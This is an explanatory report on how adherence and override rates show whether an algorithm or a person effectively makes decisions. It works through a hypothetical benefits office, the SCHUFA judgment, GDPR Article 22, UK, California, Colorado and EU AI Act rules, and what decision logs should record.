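# Override and Adherence Rates as Evidence of How Far an Algorithm Decides

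## When a person signs a decision that an algorithm recommended

Many organisations let an algorithm recommend a decision and leave a person to make it. A bank employee approves or rejects a loan with a credit assessment on the screen. A hiring manager reviews applicants whom software has already scored, and a job-centre clerk accepts or changes the category that a program has assigned to an unemployed person. Under the organisation's rules, the person decides. Whether that person decides in practice is harder to establish, and auditors, regulators and courts often count how many final decisions match the recommendation.

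### A benefits office with 1,000 cases

In a hypothetical benefits office, people who have lost work apply for a hardship payment. Software scores each application using the applicant's records and recommends granting or refusing the payment. A caseworker sees the recommendation, can open the file, and enters the final decision. In one month, the office handles 1,000 applications, and 950 of the final decisions match the software's recommendations.

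The software's output is a *recommendation*, which means it proposes a decision or points clearly to one. A score counts as a recommendation if it comes with a cut-off, for instance if the office normally refuses everyone below 40 points. The caseworker is the *decision-maker*, the person with formal authority to accept or reject the recommendation. If she grants a payment the software proposed to refuse, or refuses one it proposed to grant, her decision is an *override*. Among cases with a recommendation, the *adherence rate* is the share in which the final decision matches it, here 95%. The *override rate* is the remaining 5%, or 50 cases.

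Measuring what the software changed also requires knowing what the caseworkers would have done without it. *Baseline agreement* is the share of cases in which the decision-maker would have reached the recommended decision without seeing the recommendation. It can be high simply because many applicants fall far inside or far outside the income limit, and any competent reader of the file would reach the same result. Suppose the office's caseworkers, working from the files alone, would have matched the software in 900 cases. Showing them the recommendation then changed 50 decisions, provided it never led anyone to decide against a recommended outcome they would otherwise have chosen. A recommendation's *influence* is the change in decisions caused by showing it.

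Now suppose the caseworkers would have matched the software in only 500 cases without seeing its recommendation. The month still ends with 950 matches, so the recommendation changed 450 of the 500 decisions that would otherwise have differed from it. It was close to *practically binding*, because caseworkers could formally reject it but followed it in nearly all the cases they would otherwise have decided differently. If they would have matched it in 950 cases anyway, the software may have changed nothing, and the adherence rate would still be 95%.

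The term "adherence level" can be mistaken for the adherence rate. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, a mathematical study of how to design advice that people only partly follow, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet use it to mean the weight a person gives to the algorithm's policy relative to her own usual policy. Someone with an adherence level of zero ignores the algorithm, but her decisions can still match its recommendations 95% of the time if she would have made the same choices anyway.

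Researchers who run experiments on advice have mostly handled this difficulty by excluding cases in which the person already agreed with the recommendation. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation given that it differs from her own. They argue that reliance is undefined when the two match. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes two ways to find the relevant cases. In some experiments, participants commit to an answer before they see the advice, and the researchers look only at initial disagreements. In others, a separate control group never sees the advice and serves as the comparison. An ordinary benefits office can't use either method, because caseworkers don't record an opinion before they see the recommendation, and all of them see it.

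### Formal and real authority

Economists distinguished between signing a decision and controlling it well before today's software. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. They give the example of companies, where shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions send up.

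Their model has two people, a superior who holds the right to decide and a subordinate who makes proposals. They face several projects that look identical until someone investigates. The subordinate learns what each project is worth with probability *e* and the superior with probability *E*, and raising either probability takes more and more effort. A number α, above zero and at most one, measures how much their interests overlap. In the simplest version, α is the probability that both prefer the same project.

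A superior who has studied the projects picks the one she likes best, overruling her subordinate if necessary. A superior who has not studied them approves the subordinate's proposal, because some projects would do real damage and she cannot tell which, while his proposal is worth α times her best outcome on average. Her approval is rational, and it gives the subordinate real authority even though he has no formal authority.

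In the model, the supervisor investigates until (1 − α*e*)*B* equals the marginal cost of her effort, where *B* is the value to her of her preferred project. She investigates more when the stakes are higher, and less when her subordinate is well informed and mostly shares her aims. She also investigates less when she is overloaded, because each further activity she supervises makes it harder to attend to any one of them, and when the decision is urgent, because checking delays the project. If their interests overlap enough, she approves an urgent decision without checking it.

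The caseworker in the benefits office is in the superior's position. She has the right to decide, but the software has processed records that she has no time to read. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the theory to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers keep the sign-off. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that human approval is meaningful only when the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate the decision in practice. The analogy is inexact in one respect, because Aghion and Tirole's subordinate has his own interests and works harder when he expects to prevail, while software does neither. How well its proposals fit the caseworker's aims depends on what its developers and buyers built it to predict.

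One measure Aghion and Tirole suggest is how often superiors overrule their agents. They warn that this count can be low even when the superior is firmly in charge, because an agent may never propose a favourite project that he knows will be rejected. Overrides of software can similarly become less frequent when engineers fit the advice to the people receiving it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a project in Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommends box sizes to packers. Researchers changed the recommendation for orders that packers were more likely than not to override. Non-adherence fell by 19.3% because the advice had changed, not because the packers had become more deferential.

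The model also shows why a count of overrides alone is ambiguous. A superior overrules a proposal when she has investigated it and prefers something else, which happens in a share *E*(1 − α) of proposals. A caseworker who studies one file in ten and disagrees with half of those overrides 5% of recommendations, the same rate as a caseworker who studies every file and disagrees with one in twenty.

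### Three readings of a high adherence rate

At least three kinds of caseworker could produce the 95% acceptance rate in the benefits office. One accepts the proposal because the system made it, or because rejecting it would take more time or cause her trouble. Another reads each file, forms her own view and finds that the software's recommendation nearly always matches it. A third defers to the tool because she has seen how its past recommendations turned out and knows that it errs less often than she does on this kind of application.

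If baseline agreement could be observed, it would identify the caseworker who independently agrees with the tool, because she would make the same decisions without seeing its recommendations. It would not distinguish obedience from well-founded trust, since either can raise the number of matches from 500 to 950. Distinguishing them requires evidence about how accurate the tool is, what the caseworker knew about its accuracy, and whether she notices its errors.

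Raees and Papangelis (2026) make much the same distinction in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice. They reserve "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. In their account, someone who follows every suggestion of a highly accurate system is merely complying, even though she will score well. Attitudes are no better a measure of appropriate reliance, since a person may have to rely on a system she does not trust. The review excluded studies that measured only such things as agreement with the AI or switches towards it, and 22 papers remained.

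Poland's job centres were a real example of something like the invented office. From 2014 they used a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles using 24 data points, and the profile determined what help a person could apply for. Clerks could accept or refuse the result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an account by a non-profit that studies automated systems, cites early statistics in which clerks overrode the result in just under 1 case in 100.

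An adherence rate above 99% could mean that clerks obeyed the profiling tool or that the tool was excellent. Other evidence supports the obedience reading. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, adds in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The rate also averages over offices that worked differently. In many areas the computer's result settled the decision, while in others it was one part of a broader diagnosis. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a mixed-methods study of the same system, traces the clerks' capacity to oversee it to policy, organisation, professionalism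 and technology, a wider set of factors than the mental habits of individual clerks.

Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of discussions among American child welfare caseworkers. These caseworkers, by contrast, disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high and very low ones. When a score differed from their own view, they attributed the difference to the algorithm's heavy use of historical data and its lack of context, and they were unlikely to change the decision. If decisions in such an agency often matched the scores, most of the matches would be cases where the caseworkers already agreed with the score.

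### Why a few overrides prove little

The 50 overrides may reflect the caseworkers' own thinking, but a caseworker can also depart from a recommendation because she mistyped an entry, because a manager wanted to see some rejections, or because an applicant complained loudly. AlgorithmWatch notes that Polish staff sometimes adjusted results to meet the unemployed person's expectations. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet recount that packers in the Alibaba warehouses fitted some orders into smaller boxes than the algorithm proposed, since it ignored whether goods could fold or compress. Other packers chose larger boxes, and the researchers who studied them suspected that they did so to save effort. An override log doesn't distinguish packers who used their knowledge of the goods from packers who did what was convenient.

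Evidence that a person used judgement in one case also doesn't show that they used it in the next. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives a hiring example in *Meaningful human involvement*. A manager may carefully consider the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but reject another candidate with a click because an automated process gave that person a low score.

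### Who needs the answer

A person's legal rights can depend on whether a human was meaningfully involved in a decision about them. European data protection law gives special protection against an *automated decision*, one based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. According to the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), UK law treats a decision as solely automated when there is no meaningful human involvement, and safeguards then apply. A refused applicant at the benefits office may therefore want to show that the caseworker signed without being meaningfully involved, and the office has a motive to show the opposite. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that when a regulation excludes systems in which a human plays a role, organisations gain by claiming a "human in the loop" without being more specific. Regulators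 have to test such claims across many organisations, and a draft ICO impact assessment (2026) cites evidence that practice on meaningful human involvement is inconsistent.

Courts face the same question when they assign liability. Aghion and Tirole observed a growing view among legal specialists that responsibility for harm to outsiders should take account of the conditions that produce real authority. On that view, a director or parent company with few activities to supervise should bear more liability than one with many. In the benefits office, this argument would shift some of the blame for a wrongful refusal from a caseworker with an impossible workload to whoever set the workload. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that people may follow the computer's advice to minimise their own responsibility, but *Designing Human-AI Collaborative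 Science* warns that they may end up answering for outcomes they could not meaningfully control. The EDPS adds that organisations should not use a human in the process to deflect accountability for what the system decides.

The review itself also costs money. If the invented office spends £20 checking each file, it spends £20,000 a month. The checks changed 50 decisions that would otherwise have followed the recommendation, so each change cost £400. Whether the changes were worth that depends on how many were improvements and on how a wrongful refusal affects an applicant. Economists and auditors cannot assume either answer. Guo and colleagues cite many experiments in which people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone. In a field experiment at a car-parts retailer that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite, merchants overrode 71.24% of a tool's recommendations and reduced profitability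 by 5.77%. Their overrides raised profits on growing product lines, where the tool probably had little sales history to work from, and lowered them on declining lines.

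## Choosing the legal test that the evidence must meet

Whoever gathers the evidence has to settle the legal test first, because laws differ in how much the software must have contributed to the decision. Some apply only if no person took part, while others apply once the software has made a material difference. A refused applicant who learns that caseworkers followed the software in 950 of 1,000 cases does not yet have a legal argument, since the same figure can bring the benefits office under one law and leave it outside another.

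The main laws use four types of test:

- The decision is solely automated: no person took part in making it.
- The output is decisive: whoever signs, the result nearly always follows the output.
- The output is a substantial or material factor: it made a real difference, perhaps alongside other things.
- Human involvement is not meaningful: a person took part, but lacked the authority, the information or the engagement to change the result.

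Of these tests, only decisiveness directly concerns how often decisions match the output. A description of the workflow usually shows whether a decision was solely automated. Material influence depends on what would have happened without the output, and meaningful involvement depends on what the person did with the file. An adherence rate can support an argument under each test, but much more strongly under some than others.

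### Article 22 and token review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final word on EU law, set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must be "based solely on automated processing", and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Although the article is worded as a right, the court reads it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

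The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the outcome. It must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". These duties give organisations a reason to argue that their decisions were not solely automated.

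Read literally, "solely" would let an organisation avoid Article 22 by having someone click a button to approve each decision. European data protection regulators stated in guidelines, revised in 2018 and endorsed by their joint body, the European Data Protection Board, that an organisation cannot escape the article by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Under the guidelines, oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

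In practice, regulators apply Article 22 as a test of meaningful involvement, although its text sets a test of sole automation. The guidelines do not bind courts, and they combine two kinds of evidence that can conflict. An auditor can establish authority and competence from job descriptions and training records. "Actual influence on the result" concerns outcomes, and overrides are the obvious evidence of it. A caseworker who studies 1,000 files, agrees with the software every time and would have objected if she had disagreed can show authority and competence, but she has no overrides to show that she influenced the results.

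### How the SCHUFA judgment reached the score itself

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender then "draws strongly" on it.

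On the first of the three conditions, the CJEU held that the concept of a decision is broad enough to include a credit score. It accepted that the score was solely automated because nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was profiling (the automated evaluation of a person) and because the question before it described an automated process. On significant effects, it relied in paragraph 48 on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score leads "in almost all cases" to the bank refusing the loan. The CJEU concluded that producing a score is an automated decision where the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit.

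On this reasoning, SCHUFA, the credit agency, makes an automated decision even though a bank employee signs the refusal. The court applied "solely" to the calculation of the score, not to the bank's procedure, so it never examined how carefully bank staff read the file. Longer review at the bank would help SCHUFA only if it led the bank to lend to more people with poor scores.

The court gave a practical reason for looking beyond who signed the decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation of the score from the agency that calculated it, and the bank generally would not have the information to give her. The court thought this would leave a gap in protection and risk letting organisations circumvent Article 22. Later credit-score cases concern what the agency must disclose.

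Commentators differ on which condition the "almost all cases" finding supports. The legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) treats it as the fact that makes the score a decision. In the judgment, the finding appears under significant effects, and paragraph 50 then connects the two conditions. On either reading, much of the argument depends on the finding, so it matters what kind of number it was.

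### What "almost all cases" measured

An *adverse recommendation* is one that would harm the person concerned, such as one for refusal, detention or less support. The finding in paragraph 48 is an adherence rate for adverse scores only. It is the share of loan applications with an insufficient score that the bank refused.

The overall adherence rate can be much higher or lower than the adherence rate for adverse recommendations. Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing 20 of 1,000 applicants and lending to the other 980. Staff follow every recommendation to lend but override 15 of the 20 recommended refusals. Overall adherence is 98.5%, yet only a quarter of the adverse recommendations took effect. At a second bank, the software recommends 300 refusals and 700 loans. Staff follow 297 of the refusals but grant only 350 of the loans, because many applicants lack security. Overall adherence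 is below 65%, yet staff refuse 99% of applicants with a poor score. SCHUFA's customers resemble the second bank.

The judgment takes the figure from "the factual findings of the referring court", not from a measured log. When a national court refers a question to the CJEU, the national court finds the facts and the CJEU interprets EU law on the basis of them. The judgment gives no number of applications, period or list of banks, so it is weak authority for any claim about how often German banks refuse people with poor scores. It does establish that, in law, the score can be the decision if refusals are that frequent. A claimant in insurance or hiring has to prove the frequency in their own case, and the defendant can contest it.

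The finding also has no comparison group. If a bank refuses 97% of applicants with poor scores and 95% of those with good ones, the score barely affects its decisions. The Wiesbaden court had noted that the score normally determines whether and how the lender will contract, which suggests that applicants with good scores fared much better, but paragraph 48 gives no refusal rate for them. Even if the gap was wide, loan officers might have refused the same people without the score, after reading about their debts. The court's phrases "leads to" and "draws strongly on" describe causation, but the finding reports only how often refusals followed poor scores. A defendant with evidence that its staff would usually have made the same decisions without the score can reasonably argue that such a frequency doesn't establish causation.

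Another difficulty for the agency is that lenders ordinarily set their own cut-offs for what counts as an insufficient score. A cautious bank and a lenient one can buy identical scores and refuse applicants at different rates. The agency's legal position then depends partly on how its customers behave, which it may not be able to observe.

It is less clear whether the judgment covers an organisation that builds and uses its own software. The court's argument about circumvention involved "three stakeholders": the agency, the bank and the applicant. An authority that scores applicants itself already holds the information an applicant would want, so the gap that troubled the court is smaller. But the court read "decision" broadly to make the protection effective, and a preparatory score can settle a case as firmly within one organisation as it can when an agency supplies it to a bank. DataGuidance's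 *Hamburg* reports that the city's data protection authority applied the judgment more widely on the day it was issued, comparing credit agencies with AI systems that do preparatory work for other people's decisions. The in-house question came before the courts in the Austrian litigation over a public employment service's scoring of jobseekers, which is covered later.

If SCHUFA applies within a single organisation, an organisation whose reviewers agree with nearly every adverse recommendation remains subject to Article 22, even if they review each case carefully. This would protect applicants from disguised automation, but it would also cover an office whose reviewers agree with the software because it is good at identifying people above the income limit.

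### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a critical analysis from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the aim as moving away from a general ban and making automated decisions easier. The proposal concerned when an organisation may use such decisions, but it kept the phrase "based solely on automated processing", so it would not have settled the dispute over token review.

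No such change has become law, so in early December 2026 a claimant in the EU still relies on the original Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, where the governments negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The governments agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026) explains in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that talks cannot begin until the European Parliament also has a position. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Parliament should reach one in February.

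### Meaningful involvement in the UK and California

The UK inherited Article 22, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively. They therefore cover a dispute about a refusal in March 2026, but not one about a refusal in 2025, which still falls under Article 22. Erskine-Fox describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive regime built on safeguards.

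The new law adopts the regulators' reading by defining a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying this definition must consider, among other things, how far the organisation reached the decision by profiling. A parallel rule for police and other law-enforcement bodies uses the same definition but covers a legal effect only if it is adverse. UK courts may take account of SCHUFA, but it does not bind them, because the CJEU decided it after the UK had left the EU's legal order.

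The Act does not define "meaningful", and the fullest official account of the term is a draft. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO says a reviewer should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, and have the discretion and authority to alter it. She should also be trained in the system's logic, limits and risks, and take the relevant data into account. The ICO wants organisations to meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are therefore not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Organisations should also record how the human took part.

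An adherence rate does not match this list well, because it cannot show a reviewer's training or authority and it averages over cases that the ICO wants judged one by one. In one of the ICO's examples, an employer's clocking-in system flags a worker as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts that as meaningful involvement without asking how often the manager lets a flagged worker off. Yet in the same draft the ICO also expects the review to have "actual impact on the outcome". An organisation would read this as the ability to change outcomes. A claimant whose reviewer had made no overrides in five years would argue that an ability never used has no actual impact.

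The draft may still change. The ICO's consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026, and the regulator's 13 November report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still lists its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO must also prepare a statutory code of practice on the subject, according to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026). Ministers can separately specify by regulation when human involvement is or is not meaningful.

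California has a similar test in rules that its privacy agency made under the California Consumer Privacy Act. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using automated decision-making technology for significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing or jobs, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on it. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

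Earlier drafts also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision by supplying a key factor in it, but the agency removed that wording before adopting the rules. The drafts would probably have covered a bank whose loan officers read each file carefully but give the score great weight. The final text probably does not, and a different adherence rate would not change that.

### Material influence in Colorado and the EU AI Act

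Colorado kept the idea that California dropped. Its 2024 AI Act covered systems that made a consequential decision about a person or were a "substantial factor" in making one. A substantial factor had to assist in the decision, be capable of altering its outcome and come from an AI system. The legislature repealed the Act before it took effect and replaced it with SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. Advice or commentary that relies on the "substantial factor" definition is therefore out of date.

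Colorado's new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The National Law Review paraphrases this as a tool playing a meaningful role in the decision, which is a far lower threshold than the determining role in SCHUFA. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the law covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it. By the same date, the state's attorney general must adopt rules clarifying the disclosure requirements, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*.

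Some duties under the Colorado law concern only people who received an unfavourable decision. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) describes disclosures about an "adverse outcome", which includes a decision that materially reduces a consumer's access to an opportunity or service. An organisation preparing for the law therefore needs to count refusals separately, as a litigant relying on SCHUFA does, although the law can apply when the algorithm has much less influence on the decision.

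The EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems as products, can exempt a system from its high-risk category if the system does not materially influence decisions. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as assessing eligibility for public benefits, and systems for those uses are normally high-risk. As enacted in 2024, Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", and fits one of four descriptions, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing for an assessment. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The hypothetical benefits office's software profiles applicants by evaluating their finances, so the exemption would not apply even if caseworkers overrode half of its recommendations.

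Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. The article does not set a test for who decided, and an adherence rate of 99% does not breach it. Such a rate is a reason to check whether the reject button works, whether staff know what it is for, and whether they have been warned about over-reliance. Satisfying Article 14 also does not settle whether Article 22 applies, because a person can have every means of overriding a system and never look at the file.

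The high-risk duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*, an update from the compliance software company iubenda. The Commission was still consulting on how to classify high-risk systems in July.

### No law sets a percentage

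None of these laws sets an adherence rate above which a decision counts as automated, or an override rate that proves a human decided. They use words such as "solely", "meaningful" and "materially", and the SCHUFA judgment uses "almost all" rather than a number. Article 14 requires at least two people to separately confirm the match for certain biometric identifications, but this is a minimum number of reviewers, not a rate. UK ministers could use their power over "meaningful" to introduce a percentage.

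Leaving a number out of the legal test makes the test harder to game. If a 5% override rate guaranteed that decisions counted as human, a manager could tell staff to reverse one easy case in twenty and leave the rest to the software. But without a number, the middle of the range is uncertain. Few judges would doubt that 98% is "almost all" or that 60% is not, but 85% could go either way. Small samples add to the uncertainty. If a bank refused 19 of 20 applicants with poor scores, the observed rate is 95%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to nearly 100%. The court most needs to know that range, and an expert who reports only the observed rate leaves it out.

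### One month's figures under all four tests

The benefits office example shows how much the tests differ. Suppose that of its 1,000 applications, the software recommends refusing 300 and granting 700. Caseworkers refuse 294 of the 300 and grant 656 of the 700, which gives the 950 matches and 50 overrides. Adherence is 95% overall, 98% for adverse recommendations and 94% for favourable ones. A lawyer could also start from the office's 338 refusals and find that the software had recommended 87% of them. All four percentages are correct, but only the 98% corresponds to the finding in paragraph 48.

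We know two more facts only because the example is invented. First, caseworkers using the files alone would have refused 240 of the 300 and granted 640 of the 700. If no caseworker overrode a recommendation that matched what they would have decided alone, the software turned 54 grants into refusals and 16 refusals into grants. Second, caseworkers entered 150 of the decisions without opening the file. All 150 matched the recommendation, and 90 were refusals.

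Under a literal test of sole automation, the office's decisions do not count as solely automated, because a person entered each one. Under a test of decisiveness, a court could readily find that the software determines refusals, because 98% of adverse recommendations took effect. The causal figures support the same finding, since caseworkers would have granted 60 of the 300 payments on their own but granted only 6 with the software. For refusals, the software was therefore close to binding in practice. The argument is strongest if an outside company calculates the scores, as in SCHUFA, and in that case the company may be making the automated decision.

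Material influence is even easier to show, because the software changed 70 outcomes. The office has to divide its cases to assess meaningful involvement. The 90 people refused without anyone opening their file have a strong claim that no human was meaningfully involved. For the other 204 people whose refusal the software had recommended, the adherence rate proves little, and the relevant evidence is the caseworkers' training, authority and use of the file.

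Changing one fact at a time further distinguishes the tests. In the table's second scenario, the decisions are the same as in the first, but trained caseworkers with real authority study all 1,000 files. In the third, 150 files stay unopened, but caseworkers follow only 180 of the 300 adverse recommendations. Without the algorithm, they would have refused 150 of those 300 people.

| Is the test met? | The month as described | Same decisions, every file studied | 180 of 300 adverse recommendations followed |
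|---|---|---|---|
| Decision solely automated, read literally | No | No | No |
| Output decisive | Probably, for refusals | Probably, for refusals | Probably not |
| Output a material factor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human involvement not meaningful | Yes in 150 cases, open in the rest | Probably not | Yes in 150 cases, open in the rest |

The first two scenarios have identical adherence rates but different answers on meaningful involvement. In the third, adherence to adverse recommendations is 60%, down from 98% in the first, but the people whose files nobody opened have the same claim in both.

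Proof that an output was decisive does not always prove that it had material influence. Suppose, as a final change to the figures, that the caseworkers would have made all 1,000 decisions identically without the software. The 98% would still match the finding in paragraph 48, and a claimant could still cite SCHUFA. But the software would have influenced nothing, so the office would have a defence under a law that requires actual influence if it could prove what its caseworkers would have done unaided. Colorado's repealed wording would have blocked that defence, because an output only had to be capable of altering the outcome.

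## Recording decisions and counting overrides

The percentages for the benefits office came from a complete but invented record. A real office can calculate such percentages only if its software stored what the caseworker saw and what she did next. An auditor who receives only the final decisions can count the refusals but cannot tell which of them followed a recommendation.

### What to log for each case

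The log should cover every case with a recommendation, including those in which the person followed it. For each case it needs:

- the output as it appeared on the screen, with any score, the cut-off in force and the version of the software
- the time the output appeared, and whether the decision-maker had already opened the file
- any view she recorded before she saw the output
- the final decision, and whether she entered it herself or accepted an answer the software had filled in
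- her reason, for matches as well as overrides
- the time she spent on the case and the documents she opened
- her identity, or a code that stands for it
- any later change by a supervisor, alongside the original entry

The software should save the output when it appears. An office that reruns the calculation months later may get a different score because the applicant's records or the software have changed.

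People can also change an output without overriding it. In Poland's job centres, clerks entered most of the answers that the profiling tool scored, and AlgorithmWatch describes a question for which they had to fit the unemployed person's words into one of 22 options. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that clerks worked around the tool without openly correcting it, sometimes by choosing answers that led to the profile they wanted. A log that keeps only the last output records such a case as a match, although the clerk decided it. Saving every output with the answers behind it would reveal clerks who changed an answer after seeing the result, but not those who already knew which answer to pick.

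Timestamps show whether someone recorded a view before the recommendation appeared. A note that a caseworker typed two minutes afterward is weak evidence of what she thought beforehand. Hospital prescribing software usually avoids this problem because the doctor enters an order before the software warns about, say, an allergy. The order therefore records what the doctor wanted before seeing the warning.

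Reasons for decisions tend to be recorded unevenly or not at all. Polish clerks had to enter a justification in the system to correct a profile, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, a study of how the ministry built the tool. This rule produces an explanation for each correction but none for acceptances. Overrides can also lack explanations, and *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, which covers two Saudi hospitals, found no recorded reason for 37.7% of them.

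The time a file stays open can rule out a review more reliably than it can prove one. A caseworker who closes a 30-page file after four seconds has not read it, but if the file stays open for 20 minutes, she may have been away from her desk. If the software overwrites a caseworker's entry when a supervisor changes it, the office may lose its only evidence that the caseworker disagreed with the recommendation.

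The law leaves organisations to decide much of how they record decisions and count overrides. Once the postponed duties apply, Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically, but it sets minimum contents for the log only for certain biometric systems. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) recommends a checklist on human intervention that the EDPS wrote for EU institutions, and describes it as useful to companies too. A checklist can help an organisation judge whether its staff are able to intervene, but the organisation needs a log to find out how often they do.

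### Choices that move the rate

Two honest auditors can report different override rates from the same log because they have to choose what to count. In another month at the benefits office, the software makes a recommendation in 1,000 cases and caseworkers override 40, so the override rate is 4%. Each row of the table adds one fact or changes one counting rule and keeps everything else the same.

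| Added fact or changed rule | Overrides | Cases | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 1,000 | 4.0% |
| Include 200 further applications that received no recommendation | 40 | 1,200 | 3.3% |
| Leave out 50 cases still awaiting a decision | 40 | 950 | 4.2% |
| Leave out 200 cases that nobody opened | 40 | 800 | 5.0% |
| Count 30 partial changes as overrides | 70 | 1,000 | 7.0% |
| Count first decisions, before supervisors reversed 25 of them | 65 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
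| Treat scores below 45, instead of below 40, as recommended refusals | 90 | 1,000 | 9.0% |

Applications without a recommendation do not belong in the denominator, since there was nothing to follow or override, but the office should still publish how many there were. RisCanvi, the tool Catalan prisons use to estimate whether inmates will reoffend, shows how large that group can be. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 7,302 prisoners were involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022. Of these, 5,785 had no valid assessment at the time, either because staff had not yet carried one out or because the last one had passed its six-month limit. An override rate for RisCanvi would not measure how the prisons handled those people.

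Pending cases can make adherence look higher than it is. If 40 of 1,000 cases are overridden and 50 are undecided, 910 match the recommendation. Subtracting the 4% override rate from 100% gives 96% adherence, but only 91% of cases have ended in a match. It is safest to leave undecided cases out of both rates and report them separately, split by what the software recommended. Some deferrals are unrecorded disagreements. For example, a caseworker who doubts a recommended refusal may ask the applicant for another bank statement instead of rejecting the recommendation. If 45 of the 50 pending cases were recommended refusals, an auditor should read those files.

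Whether to include unopened cases depends on the question. A measure of how often the software's output took effect should include all 200, because each applicant received the recommended result. A study of what caseworkers do when they read a file should exclude them, because they would make the readers look more compliant than they were. An organisation that leaves them out without saying so reports a higher override rate and hides the cases where its claim to human involvement is weakest.

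Partial changes arise whenever there are more than two possible outcomes. If the software recommends paying £500 and the caseworker pays £400, she has departed from the recommendation but still granted the payment. In Poland, a change of profile could widen or narrow the help on offer. An auditor can count every departure as an override and state separately how many turned a harmful outcome into a favourable one or the reverse. The data should include the direction and size of each change so that readers can apply a stricter rule if they prefer.

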